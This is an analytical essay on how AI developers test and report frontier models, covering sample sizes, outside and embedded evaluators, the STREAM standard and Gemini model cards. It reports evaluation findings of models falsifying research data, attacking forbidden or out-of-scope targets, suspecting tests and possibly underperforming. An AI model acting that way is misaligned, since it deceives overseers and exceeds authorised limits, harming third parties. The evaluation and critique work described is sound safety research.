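For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. Twenty attempts at one task give little information about other tasks.

Detecting rare misbehaviour requires large samples. In one of Apollo's scenarios, a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had given Astra only 100 runs, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

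Apollo also did 20,000 control runs in which the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. Controls like this help to identify why a model misbehaves. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 AISI criticised many tests for scheming (a model secretly working against its developer's wishes) because they lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

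Running the tests more times can't fix the other faults. Astra often suspected it was being tested, and the testing period was short, so Apollo believes the model's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about whether it is aligned.

### What outside testers get

Outside testers can find faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to look for. But their access varies widely, so a model card needs to report what each tester was allowed to do.

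For Astra, OpenAI names the outside testers and summarises their findings. SecureBio tested versions with and without refusal training, with OpenAI's safety filters switched off for the capability tests. Apollo had three days to test, but could see the chain of thought and run tests in bulk on only two of those days. AISI didn't have time to complete its tests of how well people could monitor Astra while it worked as an agent. In long hacking exercises, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries AISI expected were missing.

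Help Net Security reports that Anthropic had AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design test the model behind Mythos 5.2. The testers it names don't include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart.

Google's safety-framework report on Gemini 3 Pro didn't name the outside testers, so readers couldn't judge their expertise or independence. Its report on Gemini 4 Argon has a general section on independent testing and another for each kind of misuse, each only about a page long. The added space is an improvement, but readers also need to know who each tester was, who funded them, when they tested the model and what access they had.

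Confidentiality terms limit what testers can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Companies have real trade secrets to protect, but the facts they consider secret may be the ones that show how risky a model is.

### Where inside and outside results differed

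Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. They have full access to the model and its training, can start before the model is finished, and can keep dangerous findings within a small group.

OpenAI's hacking tests of Astra show the value of access. Its experts let the model run for long periods with up to 64 subordinate agents and gave it no ideas of their own. Astra broke into a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. It needed 29 hours to break into a browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and another 12 to break into the official release. Irregular, an outside tester, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. If OpenAI had relied on Irregular's tests alone, it would have had much weaker grounds for rating Astra Critical.

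The need for secrecy is a weaker argument against outside review. OpenAI sensibly withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into, because the flaws might not yet be fixed. But it also shared confidential biological threat scenarios with selected outsiders, so a company can withhold dangerous details from the public and still show them to some independent experts.

The main argument against relying on the developer is that it has a product to sell and chooses the tests, comparisons and wording of the results. Mowshowitz found that Google compared Gemini 4 Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead. A company can also miss problems in good faith, because the people who trained a model may test for the faults they have already tried to fix.

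Astra looked much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test by OpenAI but much more dangerous in one by AISI. OpenAI planted a forbidden target near some very hard hacking exercises to see whether models would attack it. Sol did so in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. AISI simulated exercises in which the model appeared to have internet access by accident. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed a simulated attack on outside software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

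Both results can be right, because Astra may respect some limits and not others. In a related comparison, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might be more careful on the real internet. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. Until it finds an answer, the disagreement is a strong reason not to treat OpenAI's result of zero as proof that Astra stays within its authorised limits.

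Developers' results often agree with those of outside evaluators. SecureBio scored Astra at 57.8 per cent on its virology test, leaving out refused questions. OpenAI's scores on the same test were 55.8 per cent before adjusting for refusals and 63.1 per cent with refusals counted as correct. METR's tests also supported Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 posed a low risk in automated AI research. Two months later, however, METR's acceleration estimate cast doubt on Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

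It makes sense for both the developer and outsiders to test the model. Developers can search more deeply for dangerous abilities, while outsiders are especially useful for testing behaviour and checking conclusions that favour the company. Where their results conflict, the developer should publish both sets and try to find the cause.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside testing before a release is usually brief and artificial. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. An evaluator who works inside the company can also examine training records and how people use the model internally, which is not an artificial test that the model could recognise.

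On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They are right about the conflict of interest, because a harsh report could cost Accenture much more than the evaluation fee.

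The arrangement with METR is more convincing. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to a few categories such as customer data, privileged legal discussions and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can only require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

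These terms came after difficult negotiations. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The company still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six-person team will spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. He calls the arrangement a pilot and wants the team to grow as models become more capable. That seems right. Six people can't examine everything, so until the team grows, METR's reports should list what it did not have time to review.

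OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, dismissals like these could make other staff afraid to talk to evaluators.

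On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, described by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work against OpenAI undetected | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment under discussion |
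| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

These are useful projects, and METR's could find misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. But Mowshowitz is right that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages, can speak only to certain people, and are there for a limited time.

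Apollo's terms are a compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

### The auditors in the White House accord

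In the voluntary accord of 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Either would satisfy the accord, but an evaluator usually tests models, while an auditor checks whether a company follows its own rules.

OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. The claim is plausible, since Transluce will review some of OpenAI's safety tests. But Mowshowitz considers an evaluator's main job to be checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and none of the four agreements covers that. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 come closer, because they cover whether a developer follows its own published framework.

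## Writing the card, and judging one

The developer has to report its tests so that outsiders can check the conclusion. An entry on a capability jump needs ten fields. The table shows them filled in for the invented developer who worries that burglars will use its model to open electronic locks.

| Field | Example of an entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| **What changed** | More training on electronics problems; same tools and refusals | Readers can see which parts of the old safety argument are in doubt |
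| **Baseline model** | The last fully assessed model, tested again with the same software | Small gains since that assessment add up |
| **Size of the change** | From 3 exercises out of 10 to 7; chance could explain the gain | A big gain on a small test may be noise |
| **Configuration tested** | Checkpoint of 3 March, no refusal training, ten attempts of up to 50 million tokens | A weaker setup would give a lower score |
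| **Threat scenario** | An untrained burglar opens the lock on an apartment building | A score is evidence only about a particular harm |
| **Result** | 8 of 20 novices opened a lock with the model and 1 of 20 without it, a difference of 35 points (95 per cent interval 9 to 57) | Readers can redo the arithmetic from the raw counts |
| **Threshold** | The model can guide an untrained person from start to finish | Readers can judge whether the threshold is in the right place |
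| **What would have changed the decision** | An interval that included zero; we set this rule before the trial | The developer can't pick a rule to suit the result |
| **Outside checks** | A locksmiths' association graded the trial and may publish its own account | The developer has a product to sell |
| **Remaining doubt** | The exercise score was still rising at the largest token limit | Readers know what to test next |

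The size of the change needs an uncertainty estimate because there were only ten exercises. If both models had a 50% chance of solving each exercise, their scores would still differ by four or more about one time in nine. The trial with novices is stronger evidence, although its interval runs from a small effect to a very large one.

Before the trial, the developer fixes a rule for deciding whether the results show that the model "can guide an untrained person from start to finish", because people could otherwise argue for a long time about whether eight novices out of twenty are enough.

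Most of these fields take little work to fill in, since the developer has already made the decisions and only has to record them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety practices, wanted companies to report their results and explain how they interpret them. He also wanted better elicitation and firmer accountability, but accepted that those take more work.

### The STREAM standard

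*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much more detailed standard, with 28 criteria, but only for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | 3 | The scenario, the scores that would suggest or rule out danger, and a sample question |
| **Construction and grading** | 9 | The number and type of questions, and who or what graded the answers |
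| **Elicitation** | 3 | The exact model version, active safeguards, and the methods used to bring out its ability |
| **Performance** | 3 | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| **Baselines** | 5 | Human scores and how the testers collected them, or another comparison |
| **Interpretation** | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, forecasts, time allowed for review, and disagreements |

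The three lead authors each expanded an existing checklist by Luca Righetti, one of their co-authors, then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also tried a late draft on two real model cards to see whether different readers would reach similar scores.

A card earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it partly meets. On the criterion about dangerous scores, for example, a developer gets half a point for stating whether a test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. Full credit requires the score ranges that would count as strong evidence, the reason for them, and whether the developer set them before running the test. In the sample answer by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60 per cent, the level of science undergraduates,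 counts as strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot at an expert level. A higher score leads only to more testing, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory.

Information counts only if it appears in the card itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that the card omits, even if anyone could look it up in the benchmark's original paper. This is strict, but it spares readers from assembling the evidence themselves.

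McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade reporting rather than testing, so a developer could score full marks by thoroughly describing a bad test. None of its criteria specifically requires a comparison with the developer's previous model, so a card could satisfy STREAM and still leave readers unsure whether capabilities had jumped. The fields on what changed, the baseline model and the size of the change supply that comparison.

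STREAM also covers only benchmarks, with just preliminary guidance on trials with people. It was presented as a first version, with revisions expected, but version 1 was still the latest in October 2025.

### How real cards compare

That month, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to score the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all co-written STREAM. For most tests, two of them graded the reporting separately, then all three settled the differences. They then invited the companies to object.

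OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Partial compliance earns half a point, so OpenAI's 11 out of 20 means a score between 28 and 55 per cent.

Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, 16 were each partly met by at least one company, so the companies could improve a lot by copying each other. No company met the other seven. Most notably, none gave a sample question, a full account of its elicitation, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusion.

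One of the examples shows how an unexplained choice of test format can hide a capability jump. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio gave both models its harder version, which required them to select every correct choice, o1 scored 35 per cent and o3 scored 44. The easier version may have been near its ceiling. A reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

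Google DeepMind reported no human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers could see that the model beat earlier Gemini models but not whether that was worrying. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found the model ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

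These grades are a year and a half out of date, at least for the cards, and the graders judged companies against their own standard. Reed and colleagues also thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares more companies in less depth. The July 2025 edition of its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* rated Google's account of its biological tests as moderately detailed and Meta's, which gave no quantitative results, as minimal. The November edition covers eight developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in China. It credits Anthropic with running its final tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but notes that the company did not test for chemical risk.

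The comparisons sometimes conflict. The institute credited Google with reporting human baselines for its biological tests, but Reed and colleagues found none in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. They may have read different versions, or counted different things as a baseline. Anyone relying on a published grade should check at least one of the facts behind it.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies one reporting format to 101,843 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It finds systematic gaps, including missing information that readers need to interpret a score. The results cover less than 3 per cent of the possible pairings of a model with a benchmark, even if no pairing appears twice. Many of the possible pairings would make no sense, but the low coverage helps explain why readers often can't compare two models on the same test.

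### Reading the Gemini 3.1 Pro table

Google DeepMind's February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports all its severe-harm results in a table less than two pages long. Checking that table against the ten fields shows how much of it a reader can use.

| Field | What the card gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **What changed** | The model is "based on" Gemini 3 Pro | The new training |
| **Baseline model** | Gemini 3 Pro | A biological comparison with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had triggered an alert |
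| **Size of the change** | Figures for AI research and manipulation | Uncertainty; any figure for the rise in cyber ability |
| **Configuration tested** | Whether Deep Think was on | Token limits, attempts, tools |
| **Threat scenario** | A few words, such as "low to medium resourced threat actors" | The steps such people would need help with |
| **Result** | A verdict for each danger | Scores for biology and cyber |
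| **Threshold** | The name of each capability threshold | The value of any alert threshold |
| **What would have changed the decision** | Nothing | The whole field |
| **Outside checks** | Nothing in the severe-harm section | Who tested the model, and how |
| **Remaining doubt** | Some weaknesses of the model | Weaknesses of the tests |

Readers can check a few details. For example, Google DeepMind claims that the model did twice as well as the human reference solution, and the running times it gives for a training script support this.

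The most important number missing from the card is how many of 13 realistic cyberattacks Gemini 3.1 Pro completed. Google DeepMind had placed Gemini 3 Pro below the capability threshold because it completed none of them. The older set of 12 hard exercises could not have shown much improvement, because Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 11.

For details, Google DeepMind refers readers to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published three months before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. The older report explains the methods far better. It describes, for instance, a manipulation study in which 610 people in Britain either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards with common arguments. Google DeepMind then measured whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. But the report has no results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the February card does not confirm that Google DeepMind used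 the same methods again.

The wording changed between the two documents. In November, Google DeepMind described Gemini 3 Pro's AI research score as "substantially below" the alert threshold. In February, after the average score had risen, it described the new model as "beneath" the threshold. Unless the threshold had moved, the margin had shrunk, but nobody outside the company can tell how much was left without knowing the threshold's value.

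Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3* that the November report repeatedly "hides the football", withholding or obscuring key information. That is a little harsh on a report that discloses the number of attempts per cyber exercise and the changes in tools that prevent a strict comparison with older models. Still, some of its comparisons are hard to follow. It credits the Gemini 2.5 models with solving 6 of the 12 hard cyber exercises, while the August card credited Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with only 4. Deep Think had 50 attempts at each hard exercise and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100, which may explain the difference. Gemini 3 Pro solved five or seven more than the previous generation, depending on which figure is used.

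### Why the biological alert disappeared

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for biological and chemical risk, but six months later Google DeepMind placed the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro below that threshold. Someone who read only the two cards could conclude that the risk had fallen.

The Gemini 3 Pro report from November shows that Google DeepMind had changed several things at once:

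| | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability threshold** | Significantly assists a "low-resourced actor", with a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | Helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| **Basis of the judgment** | Mainly what the model can do | More directly, the extra harm likely in the real world |
| **Gemini 2.5 Deep Think** | Alert reached; capability threshold undecided | Capability threshold not reached, after further analysis |
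| **Gemini 3 Pro** | Not yet released | Alert not reached |

The new wording is broader because it includes people with moderate resources, but it may be harder to meet because the help must lead to additional expected harm in specific scenarios. Google DeepMind calls the revised framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

The evidence changed too. In August, Google DeepMind asked eight internal and seven outside experts to judge how much the model would help someone carry out an attack. They estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches with some parts, and their judgment was one of the main reasons for the alert. In November, experts compared Gemini 3 Pro's help at each stage of an attack with a summary of what the internet alone would provide, and found that the model added little. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a laboratory trial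 with novices, although that trial used an older Gemini model.

Google DeepMind probably reached a different finding because it had changed the threshold and how it judged the evidence. A drop in ability is an unlikely explanation. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than its predecessors on a set of biology research questions, with a notable gain over Deep Think in planning DNA cloning, and its virology score did not change significantly.

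Readers can't separate those two causes because Google DeepMind published the older model's result only under the old alert threshold and the newer model's result only under the new one. If it had also reported whether Deep Think met the new threshold, readers would know how much the revision mattered. A developer that changes a threshold should apply the new one to its previous model and publish both findings.

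In the November findings, Google DeepMind's experts concluded that the model's benefits in biology, chemistry and radiology were largely limited to saving time through "the efficient synthesis of public information". Google DeepMind judged that this was not enough to add severe harm, but it did not publish how much time people saved. It may well have been right about novices, but the hours saved by a skilled team are worth reporting, especially since outside testers found that technically trained users benefited most.

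Readers who want to follow such changes have to keep their own copies. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists only one date for each card, which may be the date of an update. For example, the date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, about ten weeks after the model's first card came out.

### What 217 pages added

In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a 14-page card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page safety report. The biological and chemical assessment took up about 12 pages, up from one row of a table for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

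Some of the extra length filled fields that the February card had left empty. Google DeepMind described outside testing and gave separate sections to its threat models for biology, cybersecurity and manipulation. It also included a section on whether the model recognised the biological tests or underperformed on them, and listed the key assumptions behind its overall judgment about loss of control. A list of assumptions is particularly useful because people can check later whether each one still holds.

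Mowshowitz approved of the split between a short card and a long report, but found the report frustrating. He wrote that it often concentrated on the wrong details and that he had "no way to tell" what many of the scores meant. A longer document doesn't help readers interpret a score unless it includes a relevant comparison or threshold.

His complaint that Argon won every comparison because Google kept changing the older model is more serious. The two older models were Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and he considered sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, the clearest case. A small invented example shows how this can mislead, with higher scores being better:

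| Measure | New model | Older model A | Older model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 80 | 75 | 85 |
| Accuracy | 70 | 78 | 65 |

If the developer compares the new model's honesty with model A's and its accuracy with model B's, the new model scores higher both times, but the full table shows that it is less honest than B and less accurate than A. There can be a good reason to use either older model, since one may be more recent and the other closer in size, but the developer should then compare the new model with both on every measure.

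The summary of severe harms also doesn't make clear whether Google thought Argon might already have reached the threshold for biological information or was only getting closer to it. Google wrote that it could not rule out Argon "approaching" several thresholds, including those for biological information and cyberattacks, but almost any improved model approaches a threshold. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had defined a more precise category for models that it could not rule out "being at" the capability threshold.

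Mowshowitz sees all three leading companies moving towards "holistic" assessments, in which the developer runs many tests and then makes an overall judgment. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the companies' decisions reasonable so far, but thinks none will commit itself in advance. The extra pages therefore made Argon's assessment easier to examine, but the final judgment may be no easier to dispute.

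### How much to withhold

Some details in a card could help an attacker. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Google DeepMind withheld the details of its threat models "to prevent misuse". McCaslin and colleagues accept that reason. Their examples of information that could be dangerous to publish include instructions for acquiring a weapon and little-known facts about specific pathogens. Even a card without instructions can draw attention to a method that attackers had overlooked.

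The argument against keeping test questions secret is that readers can't tell whether the developer is protecting the public or hiding that the questions were too easy or had little to do with weapons. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions for Claude Opus 4 as covering biological weapons and specific steps towards making them. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't learn from this description whether the model had to look up facts or plan something difficult.

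As a compromise, STREAM lets the developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms in the card that the requirement has been met. How far readers can trust the confirmation depends on the outside party's access and independence. SecureBio, which has published its own reports on tests it ran before release, is better placed to give it than a contractor that needs the developer's permission to speak.

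Redaction can also preserve more information than developers tend to assume. McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen and the trait to be modified in a sample question, but readers can still see that the model had to produce a four-part laboratory protocol, that the missing steps were about 600 words long, and that the question was of roughly average difficulty.

The danger is also limited to a few fields in the card. A threat scenario, a sample question or a precise description of what the model still can't do might help an attacker. An attacker is unlikely to benefit from knowing the number of attempts, the uncertainty of a score or the choice of baseline model. For Deep Think, Google DeepMind kept the attack scenarios secret but published how many experts had judged them.

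Developers also withhold information to protect trade secrets or to keep test questions out of future training data. Both reasons can be legitimate, but neither is about public safety. A card should give the actual reason for each omission, because a reader who accepts secrecy about a pathogen might still object to it for a token limit.

### Does disclosure penalise those who practise it?

Nathan Calvin had complained that companies which publish nothing escape criticism, and the comparison by Reed and colleagues shows how this can happen. They chose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were already among the most open companies, partly because others had published no report on their flagship models or too little to grade. As a result, these three received detailed public criticism, and less open companies received none.

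Long documents also give critics more to criticize. Mowshowitz could object to Google's choice of comparison models for Argon only because Google had published so many comparisons. A company that sees critics find fault with a competitor's 217-page document may reasonably decide to publish a 20-page one.

But openness also benefits the developer. Outsiders may find errors that its staff missed, and it can borrow other companies' methods when they publish too. McCaslin and colleagues add that good evidence can protect against too much caution as well as too little. A developer that shows exactly why its model falls short of a threshold has a stronger case against unnecessary restrictions than one that asks to be trusted. Despite his criticism, Mowshowitz came away from the Argon report thinking that the model raised no major alarm.

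The size of the penalty depends a good deal on how reviewers count results. Suppose one developer publishes 20 results, three of them worrying, and another publishes four that all look fine. A reviewer who counts only worrying results will prefer the second developer, but one who also counts missing results will notice that the second developer left 16 questions unanswered, and that any of the answers could have been worse than the first developer's three worrying results.

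STREAM already counts this way, since it scores a missing item as zero. The remedy fails if reviewers skip companies that publish too little to discuss, so the Future of Life Institute is right to include them. A table that puts Meta's lack of quantitative results beside its competitors' scores makes the omission obvious, though it can't show what Meta's tests found.
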